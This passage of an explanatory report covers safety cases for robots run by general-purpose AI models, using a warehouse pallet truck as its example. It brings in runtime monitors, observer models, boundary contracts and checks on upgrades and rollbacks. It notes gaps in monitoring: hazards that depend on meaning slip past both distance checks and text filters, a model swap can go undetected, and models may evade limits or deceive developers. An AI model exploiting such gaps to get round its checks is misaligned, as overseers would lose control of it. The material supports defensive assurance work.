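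Regulators could adopt a standard sequence in which a company is first free to restrict its system's permitted uses immediately and tell the authority afterwards. The company could then release narrow fixes under a plan the authority has approved in advance, as the FDA allows for medical devices. Before full release, a retrained driving model needs a comparison with both the previous release and a fixed early one, and a trial period in a small part of the fleet. Expanding the operational design domain (ODD) needs a new decision because the old evidence does not cover the added conditions.

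The plan also has to state how to tell whether a fix has worked. For the school bus fault, the measure could be how often the cars illegally pass the stopped buses they meet. If they pass none of the first 300 illegally, the rate is probably below 1%, and if they pass none of the first 3,000, it is probably below 0.1%. Waymo could have counted these encounters from its own logs and reported the results within weeks, long before NHTSA opened an inquiry to find out whether the fix had worked.

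## Agents built on general-purpose AI models

General-purpose AI models, also known as foundation models, learn from huge and varied collections of data and can then attempt many tasks that nobody trained them for individually. A language model takes in and produces text. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction, and produces movements for a robot. A pallet truck keeps the same job after it is repaired or retrained, but staff can change the job of an agent built on a general-purpose model by asking it for anything they can put into words.

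### What the model decides

In more cautious designs, a language model only chooses which skill to use next, from a set that engineers have built and tested separately, such as "grasp" or "place". Conventional software then works out the path and drives the motors. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes separate skills as still the dominant arrangement in deployed robots.

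Some models write the control program instead. NVIDIA's ASPIRE writes robot skills as code, tests them and keeps the ones that pass. This raised its success rate on long, unfamiliar tasks from 4% to 31% with no human involved, according to *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026).

A vision-language-action model combines perception, planning and much of the control in one network. It typically outputs a target, such as a new position for the gripper, and ordinary motor controllers move the arm there whether or not the target is a good one.

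An assessor can list every command available to a model that chooses from a menu of skills. If the model outputs positions instead, the same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on who is standing at that position.

Documented uses vary widely. Engineers had Claude plan two drives for the Perseverance rover and checked the plans before using them. Google offers its Gemini Robotics models through the cloud and in a version that runs on the robot. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati put interactive agents into homes for autism therapy and into public schools to help calm pupils (*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, 2026).

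### The pallet truck's case, claim by claim

Suppose the warehouse uses a general-purpose model to manage the pallet truck's tasks. The supervisor types "clear the dispatch bay by six o'clock". The model takes the stock list and camera images as input and sends commands such as "move pallet 31 to place 4". A conventional program still steers the truck, and the scanner and brakes still work without the model. The model affects all five sub-claims in the truck's old safety case.

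| Sub-claim | What the model can now change | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | The weight of the load | Yes, if a load sensor blocks overweight pallets |
| Detection | The aisles the truck uses and the height of the load | Yes, in tested aisles with loads that leave the sensors clear |
| Blind corners | Where pallets stand | Only if the truck may use surveyed places alone |
| Faults | What the truck is doing when something fails | Partly, after new fallback tests |
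| Hazards | The job itself | No |

The claim that the truck can stop within 1.8 metres is the easiest to maintain. If the empty truck weighs half a tonne and its brakes supply the same force whatever the load, then with a tonne on board it slows at 1.5 metres per second squared and stops within 1.35 metres. With two tonnes, it slows at only 0.9 metres per second squared and needs 1.85 metres, slightly over the limit. A model told to clear everything might choose a two-tonne pallet. A load sensor can stop the truck from lifting a pallet that heavy, and engineers can test the sensor without knowing anything about the model.

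The claim about blind corners depended on the racking staying in place. A truck that chooses where to put pallets can create a blind corner by leaving a tall stack at the end of an aisle, so a map of corners that is correct at the start of the shift may be wrong an hour later.

A new fault is that the connection to the model may fail while the truck is holding a pallet above head height, so the fallback has to include lowering the load. The old case also listed places where the truck must not stop, such as in front of fire exits, but not places where it must not leave a pallet, so a truck in perfect working order could now block an exit with one.

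The claim about hazards fails because the maker analysed only one job, fetching a pallet, carrying it and setting it down. Staff can now ask the truck to push a jammed cage free, hold a door open or lift a colleague up to a light fitting. Two weeks of recordings from the aisles wouldn't reveal the hazards of these jobs, because nobody could ask the old truck to do them. The other four claims depend on the hazard claim because it supports the statement that there are no further cases to consider. The top claim therefore fails even if the other four remain true.

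### What the old case took for granted

A driverless taxi faces widely varying conditions, but its task is always to drive somewhere. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes this as a limit on how far methods for cars can be applied to other robots, because general-purpose robots have to interpret open-ended instructions and handle objects with uncertain properties. An operational design domain (ODD) of "indoor operation" is far too vague for these robots, whose ODD has to specify the tools, payloads, kinds of object, permitted contact and how close people may be.

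The maker can bound the pallet truck's task again by restricting the commands. The supervisor may type anything, but the truck accepts only "move pallet X to place Y". With 20 pallets and 12 places there are 240 such commands, so engineers can check them all. They can't check every plan, because 20 pallets can be moved in about 2.4 billion billion orders, even before counting the choice of places. Checking single commands will reveal a place where a pallet would block a fire exit, but not two places that are harmless separately and close an aisle when both are filled.

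The old case also assumed that components stayed the same until the maker changed them. A truck maker that rents a model can't ensure this, because suppliers retire and replace models on their own schedules, sometimes without changing the name. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin and colleagues say they know of no robotics incident caused by such a replacement, but they found that a swap can be hard to detect. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash both got full marks on the same 24-item test, so the test could not have revealed that one had replaced the other.

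A harder test might distinguish those two models. But even if the 24 items were a random sample of the situations the truck meets, a model that got full marks could still be wrong in up to 12% of those situations. The maker is better protected if it runs a fixed copy of the model on the truck and checks the copy's digital fingerprint at every start. If the model runs in the supplier's data centre, the maker largely has to trust the supplier, because nobody can yet prove from outside which model is answering.

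Tests also have to resemble actual use. Van der Laan (2026), in *AI Governance in Physical Systems*, points out that the same instruction in the same surroundings can lead an agent built on a general-purpose model to different sequences of actions. One successful trial is therefore weak evidence that the next will succeed. The article comes from a certification company and a seller of monitoring software, both of which gain if customers worry about this variation, but the point is sound.

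A simple success rate can also mislead. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes counting a trial as a success only if the robot completes the task without an unacceptable violation. Suppose the truck completes 176 of 200 test instructions, but passes too close to someone in 16 of those 176. Its completion rate is 88% and its safe-success rate is 80%. The 24 failures also need sorting into safe ones, such as stopping to ask for help, and unsafe ones, such as dropping the load.

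Even the lower figure applies only to instructions like those in the test. Engineers tend to write test instructions such as "move pallet 31 to place 4", but a tired supervisor might write "get that lot out of the way". The maker could collect real instructions in a trial where the model proposes moves and a person carries them out. But staff will ask for new things once they learn what the truck can do, so their instructions will become less like the sample.

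The remaining premise is that the system stays within its permissions. The easiest way to ensure this would be to tell the model what it may not do. Qin and colleagues taught three small open models a specific prohibition and tested them on new scenarios. The models mostly became more cautious generally, and a scrambled rule with no usable content worked nearly as well as the real one. Two large commercial models made reasonable choices with or without the rule, so their behaviour came from training that the operator did not design and cannot audit. The study was small, with 14 scenarios, and the researchers favour a different solution.

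Qin and colleagues argue that months of good behaviour can't rule out that an agent's authority has widened somewhere nobody was checking, for example through a skill it has learned or an update to its underlying model.

### Certifying a boundary instead of the agent

If nobody can predict what the model will request, the safety case can be based on limits to what the truck will carry out. The certifier would approve a list of permitted commands, places, weights and speeds, together with the components that enforce it. The top claim would be that no request from the model can take the truck outside those limits, and that the risk within them is acceptable.

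Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) set out a research agenda in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*. In their proposal, the models help to interpret scenes and propose plans but don't control the machine directly. An explicit description of the surroundings, which other software can check, sits between the model and the rest of the machine. Each learned component has a written contract that states the conditions it needs and the requirements its output should meet. For example, a component that detects people would report how certain it is and how long the result stays valid, and would answer "unknown" when its conditions don't hold. Engineers would version the contracts alongside the model so that an assessor can match each contract to the right version of the model.

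*Governable Individuals* adds a rule for robots that keep learning. At deployment, the operator fixes a contract that covers the robot's purpose, prohibitions, authority, skills and body, and who may update it. The robot may learn anything the contract allows, and the system logs each change. Any change that would widen the contract needs the operator's digital signature. The pallet truck could learn a faster order for its moves without approval, but it would need a signature to work on the loading dock or to use a model from a new supplier.

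The guarantee holds only if software can work out the real effect of each command before the truck carries it out. This is feasible for a command like "move pallet X to place Y" but impossible in general for arbitrary computer code. The impossibility follows from Rice's theorem, a result in mathematical logic about what programs can determine about other programs. The boundary approach is therefore strongest for a model that chooses from a menu of commands and much weaker for one that writes its own control code.

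A boundary can also be too tight, so that the warehouse has paid for a model that can't do much, or too loose, so that the signature protects nobody. A supervisor who gets thirty requests in a shift will soon approve them without reading them. Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter procedure for routine requests, but don't say how many requests a person can judge properly. They know of no robot that has completed its working life under such a scheme.

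### Monitors and the Simplex design

Part of the boundary has to work in fractions of a second. Zheng and colleagues propose the Simplex architecture, a design for systems whose main controller is too complex to verify. A capable learned controller normally runs the machine. If a monitor detects danger, it can switch control to a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. Engineers don't have to prove anything about the learned controller, as long as the monitor switches control while the simple controller can still prevent harm.

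For the pallet truck, the simple controller is the brake. Let d be the distance to the nearest object ahead, v the truck's speed, t the reaction time and a the braking rate. The monitor allows a speed only if

vt + v²/2a + 0.45 ≤ d,

where 0.45 metres is the margin from the safety case. With a reaction time of 0.4 seconds and braking of 1.5 metres per second squared, the truck may travel at 1.5 metres per second when the nearest object is 1.8 metres away, but only at about 0.8 when it is one metre away. On a wet floor that halves the braking, the limit at 1.8 metres falls to about 1.15 metres per second. Whenever the truck exceeds the limit, the switch applies the brakes.

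The rule does not refer to the model, so it remains valid if the supplier replaces the model. It does depend on the scanner, the brakes and the right value for the floor. Like the original safety case, it also treats people as standing still. Someone walking towards the truck at 1.2 metres per second covers about 1.7 metres in the 1.4 seconds the truck takes to stop from full speed. A monitor that allows for this needs a clear distance of about 3.5 metres.

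Limits on force and energy work better for lighter machines. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, gives limits on the force, pressure and energy that the human body can bear. An arm with a moving mass of five kilograms at half a metre per second carries about 0.6 joules. The loaded truck at full speed carries nearly 1,700, and would have to slow to about three centimetres per second to carry as little energy as the arm. It therefore has to rely mainly on keeping its distance from people. Limits on area need a position signal that the model can't influence, such as markers in the floor.

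Simplex also needs a simple safe action. A truck can usually brake, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* notes that stopping can be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or supporting a person. Such a robot may have to retreat or put something down first, which makes the simple controller more complicated and harder to verify.

Permissions that expire add protection on a slower timescale. For example, the truck's permission to use the loading dock could expire after each shift, when the model version changes, or when the last scanner check is more than a day old. The truck then loses the permission even if nobody notices that anything has changed. Expiry should block new jobs instead of cutting the power, so that the truck can still set down the pallet it is carrying.

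### Hazards that depend on meaning

The distance rule would let the truck put a pallet of pool chlorine next to a pallet of acid if both places were on the approved list, both pallets were light enough and nobody was nearby. The danger comes from what the pallets contain. A monitor that measures only weight and distance can't detect that danger, nor can it detect that a pallet blocks the only defibrillator or holds food that the company has recalled.

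Language filters have the opposite weakness. Feng, Zhang and colleagues explain in *From bits to atoms* (2026) that an instruction without harmful words can lead to a dangerous movement, because a text filter doesn't check the robot's surroundings or physical limits. An instruction such as "Put the chlorine in place 4" can pass both kinds of check.

Engineers can turn some meanings into simple rules, for example by giving each pallet a hazard class and forbidding certain classes from being placed next to each other. But each rule covers a hazard that somebody has already thought of, so the rules are only as complete as the hazard list, and using a general-purpose model makes that list unreliable.

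A second model could check the main model's actions. Ramnauth and colleagues use an "observer" that compares each action the main model proposes with rules written outside that model, and can block the action, ask for another or redirect the conversation. They used it for small talk, for therapy at home, and in schools. Rules such as "do not escalate conflict" were hard to express in a form software can check, and harm could build up over many replies that were each acceptable.

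Because these deployments involved real people, they provide better evidence than a simulation of whether an observer can work in daily use. However, they concerned social behaviour, and the framework gives no formal guarantee. An observer for the pallet truck could check whether a pallet would block anything people need in an emergency. If both models were trained on similar data, they may overlook the same defibrillator. The safety case should therefore credit the observer only with the share of dangerous proposals it catches in tests.

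### Experiments on upgrades and rollback

A runtime monitor can also miss the effects of an upgrade. In one example from *Governed Capability Evolution*, a new version of a grasping skill grips 40% harder and skips an alignment check. It succeeds more often, and every grasp stays below the force limit. But the anomaly rate rises from 5% to 18%, and the procedure for returning to the old version depends on the skipped check.

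Qin and colleagues therefore put four checks before each upgrade:

- Interface: can the rest of the system use the new version without changes?
- Policy: do the existing rules cover everything it can do?
- Behaviour: does it retry, delay or break rules more often?
- Recovery: can the system still stop it safely and restore the old version?

A new version that passes the earlier checks is tested in isolation, then runs alongside the old version without controlling the system. It takes over, under monitoring, only after both steps.

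The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that grasps, aligns and places objects. They made 42 new versions of its skills, 18 good and 24 with planted faults. The checks accepted all the good versions and stopped 18 of the faulty ones. The six they missed had faults just inside the thresholds. The researchers then compared three ways of handling upgrades in 15 simulated runs of six rounds each.

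| Result in the final round | No upgrades | Immediate upgrades | Checked upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 65.5% | 72.9% | 67.4% |
| Unsafe activation | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Policy violations | 10.2% | 28.2% | 9.4% |

The 60% has a standard deviation of 49 percentage points, which is what nine runs at 100% and six at 0% would produce, so nine of the 15 runs probably ended with an unsafe version in control. None of the runs with checks did. The difference is clear, although no failures in 15 runs is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 18%.

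The checks also removed most of the benefit of upgrading. Immediate upgrades raised task completion by 7.4 percentage points, and checked upgrades by only 1.9, although Qin and colleagues say the checks preserve most of the benefit. In a separate test under three sets of rules, the checks stopped every faulty version but seem to have rejected more than half of the good ones. The paper labels that figure "false accept", which is inconsistent with stopping every faulty version.

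Of the problems that the researchers found before activation, they found 40% by running the new version alongside the old one, after isolated tests had missed them. This supports letting a new release of driving software compute its choices in the background before it controls a car.

Rollback was less reliable. After an upgrade, the researchers disturbed the arm with noisy sensors, shifted objects and delayed motors, and the system attempted 240 rollbacks. Only about 80% restored a safe, working state, even though the simulator can return the arm to its earlier state instantly. A real truck might have to lower a pallet and move clear of people before rolling back. The researchers estimate that only 58% would have succeeded without the recovery check, but they calculated this from recorded data and didn't rerun the whole experiment.

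The experiment used no real robot, and the researchers planted faults of the kinds that their checks were designed to detect. Real retraining could cause faults that none of the checks cover. The upgrades changed individual skills, while the agent that chose between them stayed fixed. The paper argues that the same checks would work for a complete model, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a supplier replaces the model that makes the choices, which is the change that matters most for the pallet truck.

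### Graded trust and safety cases that stay current

A certifier could also assign a machine a level of trust instead of approving or rejecting it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes six levels.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing yet, however impressive the demonstration |
| T1 | Predefined behaviour within physical limits, with constant human supervision |
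| T2 | Selected skills, with a person ready to step in |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions, such as specified warehouse picking |
| T4 | Several tasks, including foreseeable failures without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that people keep justified while the system and its surroundings change |

A level applies to one configuration, task and place. A strong model can't make up for weak monitoring or missing evidence. The old pallet truck might support a T4 claim within its few aisles, but the same truck with a far more capable model starts at T1 or T2. A level can fall when evidence expires, monitoring stops working or the configuration changes.

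The proposal is a way of describing evidence, not a certification scheme. It leaves the numerical thresholds to later standards, so two assessors could give the same truck different levels today. People may also repeat a label without its conditions, and a buyer who hears that a truck is "T3" may not ask which floor, loads and software the label covers.

The same survey describes how a claim could be kept current during use. For each assumption, the operator specifies a signal, a threshold, a response with a deadline, and a responsible person. For the assumption that the floor is dry, the speed limit could be lowered immediately when a moisture sensor by the dispatch door reads above a set value, with the shift supervisor responsible. After a change or an incident, engineers would repeat only the tests that support the affected claims.

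This would have solved the wet-floor problem in the original safety case, but only because somebody had written down the assumption. A sensor can't track an assumption that nobody recognised, such as the belief that staff will never ask the truck to hold a door. The monitors can also fail or produce so many alerts that people ignore them. The survey presents a framework but no experiment showing that cases updated this way prevent accidents.

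### Safety cases for AI models

The company that supplies the model may have its own safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper for that year's conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, compares such cases with those for physical systems. It notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks, and that Britain's AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

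Safety cases for AI models differ from those for aircraft or nuclear plants mainly in timing. Safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants start with the design and continue until the system goes out of service, while those for AI models mostly address the decision to release a finished model. An aircraft engine is safe partly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it confirm those choices. AI developers more often argue that a model is safe because they looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find it.

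Some of the published examples also omit the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. In one, the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack is supported by evidence alone. This is like presenting the pallet truck's forty stops without explaining why the dummy resembles a person.

Feakins and colleagues add that AI researchers justify safety cases by their success in other industries, so the justification fails if the researchers don't use those industries' methods. This reasoning is valid, but the evidence of that success is weaker than either side suggests. Habli, one of the three authors, had earlier reviewed the evidence that safety cases are worth their cost and called it poor.

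Developers also have a practical reason to concentrate on the finished model. An engineer can trace a weak bracket to a drawing, but usually can't trace a model's mistake to one decision in its training. That makes evidence from development harder to use, but it still has value, because choices about training data or the readability of a model's reasoning can prevent or create hazards before any test takes place.

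For the truck maker, a bigger problem is that the two cases cover different risks. The model's case typically concerns catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or attempts to deceive its developers. It could support a claim that the model doesn't deliberately evade its limits, but it doesn't cover pallets and fire exits, and the truck maker usually can't get the training records that would fill the gap. The maker therefore has to build its own case around the boundary and treat the supplier's case as minor supporting evidence.

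### What existing standards certify

Several standards apply to parts of such a machine. IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard, covers faults in safety functions and defines the Safety Integrity Levels. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO/TS 15066 adds limits for contact with people. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety and AI together, but it is a technical report, so it gives information and guidance rather than requirements for a product to meet.

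A maker can use these documents to get a scanner, a brake or a robot arm assessed, but not to certify that a general-purpose model will choose sensible tasks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that no single framework covers all of learned intelligence, physical contact, evaluation and supervision during use.

The boundary approach suits agents built on general-purpose models because it puts the safety functions into simple parts that the old standards can handle. From January 2027, the EU's Machinery Regulation should give makers more reason to build separate scanners and speed limits, because a maker that keeps the model out of every safety function avoids the outside assessment that learned safety components may need. As a result, outside assessors may never check whether the model makes other dangerous mistakes, such as putting chlorine next to acid.
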